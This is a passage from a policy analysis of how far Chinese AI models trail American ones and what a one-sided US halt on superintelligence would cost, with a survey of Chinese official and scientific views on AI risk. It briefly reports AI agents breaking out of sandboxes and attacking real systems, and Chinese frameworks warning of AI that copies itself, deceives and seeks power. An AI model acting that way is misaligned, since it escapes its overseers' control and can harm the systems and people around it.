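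The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked as capable as American models only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that aren't public, so developers could not have trained their models on those questions. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The text of DeepSeek's report conceded a longer lag than its benchmarks suggested, of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

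Headlines about the American lead often rest on a single test. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the lead, citing its first place in a ranking of front-end coding, which produces what users see on a web page. People's votes for the result they prefer determine that ranking. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* compared the ranking with a benchmark of research-level mathematics, on which Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent and some American models scored close to 90. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi put the model at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six, and noted that a preliminary estimate placed it exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

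Gaps in percent cause the most confusion because they don't correspond to a fixed amount of time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the gap in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as 2.7 percent. In October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Yet Tom's Hardware cites a late-November index by the company Artificial Analysis on which the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. On an easy test, all the models score near the top and the gap almost vanishes. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5, for example, both got 96 percent on one of CAISI's high-school mathematics competitions. A small percentage can also represent a lot of time. On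 Epoch's index, eight points is a difference of only 5 percent but about seven months of progress. Stanford's 2.7 percent and CAISI's eight months could therefore both be right.

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Its lead in ability is much smaller than that, because each further step in ability takes several times more compute than the one before. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later, though Epoch calls the Grok estimate speculative. The two models scored almost the same on the index, 147 for Grok 4 and 145 for Kimi. The American total is also split among several rival developers, who use much of it to serve customers. Compute is a better guide to who could keep advancing without anyone to follow than to who is ahead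 today.

### Why a halt costs more than safety rules

Scher and colleagues write that a one-sided American pause "might buy around six months", citing another work but giving no calculation. The figure is close to the measured lag, and it makes sense if Chinese developers kept their present pace after the Americans stopped. They add that an agreement between the United States and China alone would also fail, probably within a couple of years, when the next closest country caught up.

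People sometimes answer this with a much more reassuring calculation from *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He estimated the cost of the safety bills then under discussion, which mostly required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. From the budgets of two nonprofits that do such tests, he guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, or at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People in AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for rules that campaigners might ask for next. With 2 percent added to its costs, a country that could have trained a model ten times larger than its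 rival's could still train one about 9.8 times larger.

Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of compute are worth equal amounts of time, this 2 percent loss would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, ordinary safety rules would shorten it by only a month or two.

But the calculation doesn't apply to a halt. A 2 percent cost makes each American model slightly smaller but doesn't slow American progress, so the lead shrinks once, by a few days, and then stays about the same. In a halt, American developers stop advancing, and at China's present pace the lead shrinks by a month every month. The compute advantage no longer protects the lead, because American developers can't legally use their chips for the training runs that matter. Alexander notes that most people who want a pause want a mutual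 one, and he doesn't estimate what the US would lose by stopping alone.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines measures between these extremes. It concludes that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI in research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Making companies wait longer to release finished models would shrink it even less, because Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from them. These findings support the view that the United States could regulate on its own without falling behind, but they cover only slowdowns, in which American companies would keep making progress.

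### Drawing level and reaching superintelligence

The effect of a complete American halt depends on the Chinese lag, L months, and the work remaining between today's frontier and superintelligence, D months at the American pace. Without a ban, American developers reach superintelligence after D months. If they stop today and Chinese developers keep advancing at the American pace, the Chinese catch up after L months and reach superintelligence after L + D. With a lag of seven months and two years of work remaining, they would catch up in seven months and reach superintelligence in 31. The halt would delay superintelligence by seven months, and Chinese developers would build it instead of American ones.

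Chinese developers might not keep up that pace, however, because some of it comes from following American companies. One way to follow is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. Chinese companies also reuse methods that American companies have shown to work, buy the same training material for less, read published research, and benefit from espionage and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that without all this they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

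After an American halt, Chinese developers could keep learning from released American models until they caught up, and would then have to advance on their own. If they did so at a fraction s of their present speed, they would reach superintelligence L + D/s months after the halt. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that following American developers halves the Chinese lag, but that is an estimate of how far behind they are, and we can't infer from it how fast they would advance alone. The half speed used below is only an illustration.

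| Work remaining (D) | China draws level | China arrives, present pace | China arrives, half pace after drawing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 2 years | 7 months | 31 months | 55 months |
| 5 years | 7 months | 67 months | 127 months |
| 10 years | 7 months | 127 months | 247 months |

In every row, China catches up after seven months, but it takes anywhere from about one year to more than twenty to reach superintelligence. So "China would catch up in six months" is a reasonable estimate of when China would match today's models, but people are wrong to take it as an estimate of when China would have superintelligence.

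Whether China is four or nine months behind also matters less than how large D is. Raising L from four months to nine delays every arrival date by five months, while raising D from six months to ten years delays arrival by nine and a half years at the present pace and by 19 years at half pace. Losing the leader also matters more when D is large, because China would have more work to do alone.

Nobody knows the value of D, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They cite forecasters whose median dates for AI taking over AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and they think substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. Taken at face value, these estimates put D anywhere from under two years to about ten.

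This uncertainty is a problem for both sides. A supporter of a ban who says that superintelligence is only a year or two away is assuming the top rows of the table, in which an unconstrained China would build it soon after the Americans would have. One who replies that China would need decades is assuming the bottom row, in which a ban is less urgent. An opponent who warns of permanent Chinese dominance within a few years must also assume a small D and defend it.

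The half-speed assumption could easily be wrong. Thezvi thinks distillation from Anthropic's models contributed to Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and more of them now stay there to work. Chinese developers at the frontier could also use their own models to speed up research, as American companies already do. CFR suggests this practice may be widening the American lead, but during a halt it would benefit only China. However, China has much less compute, and each new advance would require more of it.

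The wording of a ban could also affect how quickly China catches up. On the broad reading of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, American companies would have to withdraw their best existing models. That requirement would hurt the United States more than any other in the bill, but it could also slow China the most, because Chinese developers could no longer distil those models. If this halved their speed from the first day, they would catch up after 14 months instead of seven.

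If China kept its present pace, a three-month halt would cut a seven-month American lead to about four months, and a year-long halt would put China about five months ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that uses this reasoning. Amodei argues that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

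The United States might be able to regain a lead lost in this way. If Congress repealed a ban on the day China drew level, both countries would be D months from superintelligence and the United States would still have far more chips. If Congress waited longer, American companies could start by copying Chinese models. The lead would be hardest to recover in a fast takeoff. The United States would have time to notice and respond if several years of work remained, but it might not if only six months remained, especially if Chinese developers kept their best models secret or American research teams had already broken up.

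### How export controls change the lag

American controls on chip exports could slow China both while it catches up and after it draws level. When Alexander wrote, Chinese companies trained mainly on American chips that they had stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in since. They also rented American chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. Alexander reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. These figures cover only new chips and don't directly measure how capable each country's models would be.

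Supporters of controls can point to some recent evidence that controls work. After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models) reportedly postponed releases because it was short of chips. American companies have also made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the two changes together could lengthen the lag of Chinese models to nine months. But although broad controls have been in force since 2022, Epoch's average lag since 2023 is only seven months, and UK AISI's gap on hacking narrowed between 2025 and 2026. These figures cannot rule out that the lag would have disappeared without the controls.

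Critics argue that cutting China off from American chips, such as Nvidia's, gives it more reason to develop its own chip industry. DeepSeek, for example, is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software to run on them. Others say that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, or that too large an American lead would frighten Beijing into a crash program.

Alexander replies that China wants self-sufficiency anyway and would buy American chips while continuing to develop its own. He also finds no evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones. His first point seems right for the next few years, because selling chips would add to Chinese compute immediately, while any loss to Chinese chipmaking would come later. DeepSeek's move doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect it whether export controls had forced the company to adapt or China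 was already determined to make its own chips.

Chinese chipmaking matters most if superintelligence is far away. Alexander expects it to take a decade or more to catch up. Export controls would have little time to slow anyone if only six months of work remain, and Chinese factories may have replaced the missing chips before the end if ten years remain, so controls would probably have the most effect between those extremes. With two years of work remaining, reducing China's solo pace from a half to a third would delay its arrival from 55 months to 79. Lengthening its initial lag from seven months to nine would add only two months.

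A domestic ban could make export controls harder to maintain. American companies that could no longer train larger models would need fewer new chips, so chipmakers would have more reason to lobby for sales abroad. Nvidia already lobbies for permission to sell advanced chips to China. A legislator who relies on export controls to limit the damage from a one-sided halt should write them into the same law, but the Act does not include them.

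Some people in Washington would rather lengthen the lead before slowing down. When Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody gave her a clear answer. The answer depends on how long the halt has to last. A seven-month lead could cover a pause of a few months for testing. Even the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates if China were unable to follow would cover only about a year. No measured lead comes close to the decades that MIRI has in mind.

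## What Chinese officials and scientists say about the danger

An American halt would give away the lead only if Chinese developers carried on. The ceding argument's second premise is that they would, and Chinese officials' statements about the danger are part of the evidence for or against it. Officials in Beijing have warned since 2024 that AI could escape human control, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. But Beijing has not endorsed a ban on superintelligence or a slowdown.

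Both sides of the American debate can find supporting quotations in this record, because an official can name the danger, want rules against it, and still refuse to stop developing AI. President Trump has said that AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nobody takes that as a sign that he would accept a halt. A Chinese official's warning should be read the same way, as evidence that the official sees a danger but not of what he wants done about it.

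### How to weigh a Chinese source

Xi Jinping's speeches carry more authority than any other source, because officials throughout the Party and the government have to match their own statements and plans to them. But the speeches are very general. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, he leaves others to work out what that requires, which could be anything from an off switch to a ban.

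Binding law is narrower but is better evidence of what the state will do, because it imposes costs on Chinese companies. China has rules for particular kinds of AI but no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, said at a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Companies face no penalty for ignoring a regulator's framework, but it shows which dangers regulators think are worth planning for, and later standards can make parts of it compulsory.

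*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the journal in which the Party's Central Committee explains its thinking to officials. An article there by Xi counts as a leader's speech. An article by a staff writer or outside expert is not policy, but it shows that the editors consider a view acceptable and want officials to read it.

A Foreign Ministry spokesman states the government's position, but usually in answer to a reporter, so readers need to know the question to understand the statement. *Global Times* is a tabloid under *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Its editorials are often harsher than official policy, and foreigners quote them far too much because they are the easiest Chinese opinions to find in English. A scientist at a state institute still speaks for himself, but it matters where his words appear, because an editor at *People's Daily* would not print an interview that he thought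 the leadership would object to.

The intended audience also matters. An English editorial is written for foreigners, while a technical framework in Chinese is mainly meant to show Chinese companies and officials what the regulator expects of them. If Beijing only wanted to look responsible abroad, it would have less reason to put its warnings in such a framework.

### What the regulators have written

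The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and much of the country's AI, oversaw a safety framework in September 2024 that described a future loss of control over AI for the first time. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the same Reuters report, the drafters could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with humans for control.

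The CAC's expanded version of September 2025 adds a possible cause of these events, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence. It also contains a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert explained on the CAC's website that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

Americans would call that leap a fast takeoff, and people in Washington mostly treat it as a reason to hurry. But in the CAC's scenario, the AI itself gains the power, and the country that built it is in as much danger as everyone else. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have less to gain from winning a race than proponents of the ceding argument assume. The framework shows that Chinese regulators have considered the scenario, but not that the country's leaders believe it.

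In the latest update, published on September 14, 2026, the regulator wrote that AI was increasingly capable of carrying out tasks for people, interacting with the physical world and engaging in deception, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. These are things AI can already do, whereas the loss-of-control passages of 2024 and 2025 were about what it might do in the future.

China has also begun to regulate AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers must improve their ability to notice, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard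 on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first in the world.

"Loss of control" has a weaker meaning in the agent policy, which assumes that the operator can still step in, than in the frameworks, which describe an AI that seeks power for itself. A Chinese official who uses the term could mean either. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, described a danger between these two when she asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of sandboxes (isolated environments for testing) and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox and attacked the model library Hugging Face in July. The worry applies to Chinese models too, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox belonging to the British AI Security Institute in August.

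All of these texts identify a danger and call for rules, but none calls for developers to stop or to train less powerful systems. CNA contrasts the Chinese approach with Western calls to pause the most capable models until safeguards catch up, and notes that Beijing has spent 2026 pushing AI into every industry.

The closest thing to an AI slowdown on record in China came in 2023, when Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. They released a number of major products after the rules took effect that August. Beijing was willing to let its companies lose time to American competitors, even as ChatGPT became famous, in order to have rules in place first. This is evidence against the claim that China will never hold back a technology it wants. But the delay lasted only months, and China's censors had their own reasons to want chatbots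 under control. It also applied only to public release, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop training.

### What the leaders have said

The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the starting point for China's diplomacy on the subject, calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to regulate it according to risk. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that keep other countries from developing AI, an implicit complaint about American chip controls. The ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 combines work on safety with plans for more digital infrastructure and wider use of AI, including in poorer countries. Both documents call for rules and assume that AI development will continue.

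In 2025 Beijing also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials have suggested basing in Shanghai. Xi promoted it that autumn at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea, where he said that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", as Dawn reported. The proposal is of some interest to supporters of a worldwide ban, because a ban would need an international body to set rules. But Xi presented the organization as a way to spread the benefits of AI. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, which lets Beijing appear more cooperative than Washington without agreeing to anything specific.

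Xi came closest to the subject of superintelligence at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. "We should ensure that AI is always under human control," he said, and he told officials to watch both the risks inherent in AI and those that arise from its use. He then said that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, according to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters took this as criticism of American chip controls. On that reading, Xi named the danger and also demanded better access to the hardware for building more powerful AI, without treating the two as being in conflict.

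The ministry had already called for human control in the 2023 Initiative, but the demand gained weight inside China when the country's leader repeated it at its main AI conference. It still includes no test for whether humans are in control, so officials could cite it to support a ban on self-improving AI or to argue that a human signature on each new training run is enough.

### The security minister and the Party journal

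Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, published an essay on AI in the state magazine *China Cyberspace* on September 13, 2026. Most of it is about what people might do with AI. Mint's article on the essay lists his concerns as faked video and audio of senior officials, cheaper cyberattacks, large-scale espionage by foreign agencies, and faster targeting in war. Chen named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to Chinese infrastructure. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction.

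Chen's focus doesn't mean that the Chinese leadership dismisses extinction. He is in charge of counterintelligence and of protecting the Party's hold on power, so he would naturally write about spies and subversion. His essay shows which dangers a powerful part of the government puts first, and a ban on superintelligence would do little about most of them, since existing AI can already do things like fake a video of a minister. Chen also wants countries to cooperate on risks while preventing any single country from monopolizing AI, and he asks for stronger AI security at home. Supporters of a ban who hope to persuade people like Chen would do better to stress that a superintelligence could end Party rule than that it could end humanity.

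*Qiushi* went much further on November 16, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. In reactions collected by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It does not call for a slowdown.

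The translation is open to some doubt. *Qiushi* used 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a burst of intelligence. Chinese journalists usually write 智能爆炸, with the ordinary word for an explosion, when they discuss the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". So the journal may not have meant exactly the runaway process Good described. The choice of word matters less than it might, because the threat to human survival doesn't depend on it.

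Anyone who cites the November article should also know that *Qiushi* published other articles in 2026 stressing AI's strategic importance. In the spring, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), from the journal's economics desk and a research institute, wrote in a long survey titled *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* that China had entered the first tier of AI development and reached a critical window. In May, Yu (2026), the head of a state research academy for information technology, reminded readers in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. A July commentary by the pseudonymous Wen (2026) is titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"), but it opens by praising AI as a strategic technology that is leading a new industrial revolution.

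Officials who read the journal all year would have learned that China must develop AI quickly, that AI must remain a tool, and that it might one day threaten everyone's survival. An American who quotes only the spring articles, or only the November one, misrepresents what those officials were told. Before November, a Chinese official who wanted to raise the possibility of human extinction could cite a technical framework and an expert commentary. Now he can also cite the Party's own theory journal, which makes the subject safer to discuss. The November warning is still new, and its importance will depend on whether officials take up the subject.

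### How Beijing received American calls to slow down

The American call that drew the strongest Chinese reaction was a September 12 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in which he asked AI companies to pace the development of frontier AI. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" for the world, and that the United States should keep its controls on chip exports and take other measures to slow China.

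*Global Times* responded the next day with an editorial calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and keep China out of global governance. It dismissed the idea of containing Chinese AI as an "unrealistic delusion". On Monday *China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, said that support for moderating development from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk was a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Its editorial compared their plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

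The Foreign Ministry's statement is the most quoted and probably the most misunderstood. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. According to Mint, Guo criticized "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" when a reporter asked whether China's AI industry posed a threat to the United States. These look like two translations of one answer. If so, the fearmongering he objected to was about China. Many accounts, including the Wall Street Journal's, instead present his remark as a rejection of warnings about AI or of calls to slow it down. He is unlikely to have been denying that AI could be dangerous, because the CAC published its updated safety framework the same day.

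*Global Times* had also treated the danger seriously a few days earlier. On September 10, a Chinese news site carried its report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In the translation that Cowhig (2026) published in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, the report relays their fears without mocking them or hinting at an American plot. The hostile editorial came after Amodei had connected the danger to chip controls. Even there, the newspaper argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

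The containment reading is self-serving but has some basis, since Amodei asked for measures that would keep China behind, and his plan would have American companies slow down with their lead secure. A Chinese official who feared superintelligence as much as Amodei does could still refuse those terms. The reaction is good evidence that China would not follow an American slowdown that came with tighter chip controls. It is much weaker evidence about how China would respond to a halt that bound both countries equally, because nobody had offered Beijing one.

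This is a problem for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose foreign-policy clause names export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad. Stricter controls would reduce what the United States loses by stopping alone, but they would also give Beijing its best reason to see the whole law as an attempt to contain China. The sponsors could answer that their law, unlike Amodei's plan, would stop American companies completely, and that no country would give up its own frontier AI development just to trick a rival. But the same clause is unlikely to both keep China behind and persuade it to join, so legislators still have to decide which they are counting on more.

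Some Chinese commentators see a commercial rather than geopolitical motive behind AI companies' warnings. An article by the technology outlet AppSo, republished as Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), argues that safety audits protect the leading companies from competition because only they can afford them. It also accuses these companies of circular reasoning for saying that AI is dangerous and then that stronger AI is needed as a defense. American critics of the same companies make similar arguments. AppSo's writers are equally suspicious of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who disputes the warnings and whose company sells AI chips.

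### Scientists, commentators and the public

A few prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than any official and supported a halt. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Because the Statement names no country, their signatures don't show whether they think China should stop if the United States does not.

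Yao and Zhang had already taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on five red lines for AI. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, increase its own power unduly, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers.

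These red lines overlap heavily with the six precursor traits in the Sanders and Casar bill. Both lists include self-improvement, weapons, cyberattacks and deception, so a Chinese negotiator would find the bill's concerns familiar. The lists differ most on AI research. The scientists would allow AI to improve itself with human approval, while the bill would forbid any system able to automate AI research, even with approval. The two countries could agree more easily on the scientists' version, but the bill's version would be easier to check because an inspector can test what a system can do more easily than establish who authorized it.

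Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the official People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into a disaster it could not recover from. He doubted that training with human feedback, the main method now used to make AI follow human values, would work on a superintelligence. He said that the first superintelligence might be built without international cooperation, but that making it safe for everyone would require cooperation and an international body that can enforce its decisions.

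The state press then translated the interview for foreigners. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) gave it the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", and the editor's note mentioned the open letter calling for a prohibition. This is as close as the official press has come to recommending restraint, and it shows that a Chinese scientist can recommend it in public without getting into trouble. But Zeng was speaking for himself, and he asked for a slightly slower pace, not a ban. He also placed the greatest responsibility on developed countries with advanced technology. His interviewer had complained that some of those countries were going at full speed, so a reader could easily conclude that it was the Americans who should slow down.

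A commentary in the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese business newspaper, comes nearer to an American bill. Its proposal, republished as Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), sorts AI that improves AI into five levels:

- Ordinary help with research would need no extra limits.
- Systems that optimize toward a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs.
- Systems that form their own hypotheses or change their own structure would face limits on resources and compulsory outside tests.
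- Systems that do most of the research would need a special license and continuous audits.
- For full recursive self-improvement, unsupervised development would be forbidden in principle, and any experiment would need the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

The top level resembles the "skinny bill" Casar has suggested, but it would permit supervised experiments. The commentary also argues for acting through governments because competition leaves companies with no incentive to slow down by themselves, a reason American supporters of a ban would recognize. According to the commentary, as of July no leading company had slowed development of its models on its own because of the risks. This is a newspaper's proposal, and no ministry has adopted it.

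Other Chinese academics think the concern is exaggerated. In *超级智能是AI领域的新"话术"吗* (2026), Wu Jing and Dong Yize of Nanjing Normal University describe superintelligence as a vague concept that the industry promotes to win resources and establish commercial and technological dominance. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a review based on research at Google DeepMind, treats superintelligence seriously but describes a single, instantaneous explosion as unlikely. It predicts a series of advances, held back by shortages of data and energy. If that is right, a small lead would matter less.

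Tse told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. He knows both communities, but this is his impression rather than a survey finding. Engineers at Chinese companies seem less worried than the professors. Several told the Wall Street Journal that the technology was too young for an existential threat to be near. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American laboratories work with more advanced systems and so "may see more dangerous things". If she is right, Chinese engineers should become more concerned as their models improve, later than their American counterparts by about as long as Chinese models trail American ones.

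We can learn little from existing surveys about how the Chinese public would view a ban. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos polls online, and it cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. The larger problem is that the question was about products and services, and someone who likes a translation app can still oppose building a machine that outperforms humans at everything. Pollsters would need to ask about superintelligence directly and specify whether the ban would also bind the United States. Public opinion also constrains the Chinese government much less than it constrains the US Congress.

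### Real concern or diplomatic positioning

One can read the record as evidence that the Chinese government is coming to take the danger seriously. In 2024, before the recent alarm in America, its regulators raised the possibility of losing control of AI, and they have returned to it every year since, in technical documents that few foreigners read. The warnings have also appeared in more authoritative places, moving from a framework to a speech by Xi and, in November, to a Party journal that named the threat to human survival. Officials are now writing compulsory standards for AI agents, which will cost Chinese companies money.

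One can also read China's talk of safety as diplomacy. Almost everything Beijing asks for internationally would suit a country that is behind in AI. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in September, Xi called for an "open ecosystem" for AI and a governance framework based on consensus. An open ecosystem suits companies that give their models away, and governance by consensus gives China a say over the rules. Beijing's opposition to "overstretching" national security is an argument for selling it chips. Concern about safety also makes China look like the responsible power to countries choosing whose AI to use. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di is a scholar, not an official, but a government that followed his advice would have good reason to talk about safety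 whether or not it feared the technology.

A Chinese official can sincerely fear a loss of control and also see that saying so helps China, just as Amodei can sincerely fear the same thing and also run a company that would benefit from chip controls. A legislator needs to know whether Beijing is concerned enough to give something up, and she can't learn that from more warnings.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose she thinks real concern and mere positioning are equally likely. Beijing would very probably issue warnings either way, perhaps with 90 percent probability if the concern is real and 80 percent if it is not. Hearing a warning should then raise her confidence in real concern only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose Beijing put a binding limit on how powerful a system its own companies may train. She might think this 30 percent likely if the concern is real and 5 percent likely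 if it is not, so seeing it should raise her confidence from 50 to 86 percent. These numbers are made up, but a binding limit would be much stronger evidence than a warning even if they were somewhat different.

With the same numbers, the absence of such a limit should lower her confidence only to 42 percent. A government that was truly worried, but seven months behind a rival that refused to stop, might well keep going too. People who argue that China can't be serious because it hasn't slowed down ignore this. By their reasoning, Chinese officials could dismiss every American who has warned about superintelligence while the United States raced ahead.

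Several other sacrifices by Beijing would help to distinguish the readings. It could restrict the release of open-weight models with dangerous abilities, although those models are its best means of winning users abroad. It could accept foreign inspectors in its data centers. It could keep pressing for limits after Washington relaxed its chip controls, when the warnings would no longer serve as an argument against those controls. Its response to a dangerous American model would also help, and there is one example. When Anthropic released Mythos, officials were alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to the Wall Street Journal. This suggests that in 2026 the government feared what a rival could do with AI more than it feared AI itself.

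The most direct test would be to offer Beijing a halt that binds both countries, with verification and without new chip controls. If Chinese officials refused even to discuss it, the second premise would be much stronger than it is now. If they began to argue about terms, it would no longer be safe to assume that China won't pause. Washington has not made such an offer. Trump said that he and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI at their November summit, and Bessent said they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

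## Whether China is racing to superintelligence or spreading existing AI

The Chinese government does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence. Its published plans are mainly about spreading existing AI through the economy. But Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, says it is working toward superintelligence. Other Chinese companies want to build AI at about human level, and some are trying to build AI that improves itself. The government has not told any of these companies to stop.

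The second premise of the ceding argument is that China would keep working toward superintelligence after an American halt. This holds as long as Chinese companies keep going and their government lets them, even if the state isn't running a race. A state-run race would matter mainly because it could go faster, since a government can put the money, chips and engineers of many companies into one project.

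The goals of Chinese companies, the goals of the state and what either could build are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A chief executive's speech shows what his company wants, or at least what he wants investors to think it wants. A national plan shows what officials will reward. Neither is evidence that the necessary chips exist. Qian finds that Americans who fear falling behind often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, usually because they read central policy documents as descriptions of what China can already do.

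### What a state race would look like

A government racing to superintelligence would probably make it a national goal, fund a central project to build it, concentrate the country's compute on that project, and keep the work secret. The United States did the equivalent of all four in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

China's national goals for AI are different. In October 2026 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures on science and industry. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* lists the AI measures: wider use in manufacturing and consumer products, self-reliance in critical technologies, and systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. The title again uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, did call AI the main battleground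 of China's rivalry with the United States in his September essay, according to Mint. But a country can compete hard over AI without trying to build a superhuman system.

A central project is harder to rule out. Beijing supports research on general AI, including at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with government backing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also public, helped write a paper in September 2026 on how AI could come to improve itself without people. Institutes like these would be the first places to look for a state program. But any such program leaves out the teams that build China's most capable models. Those teams work at companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which compete with one another for customers and staff.

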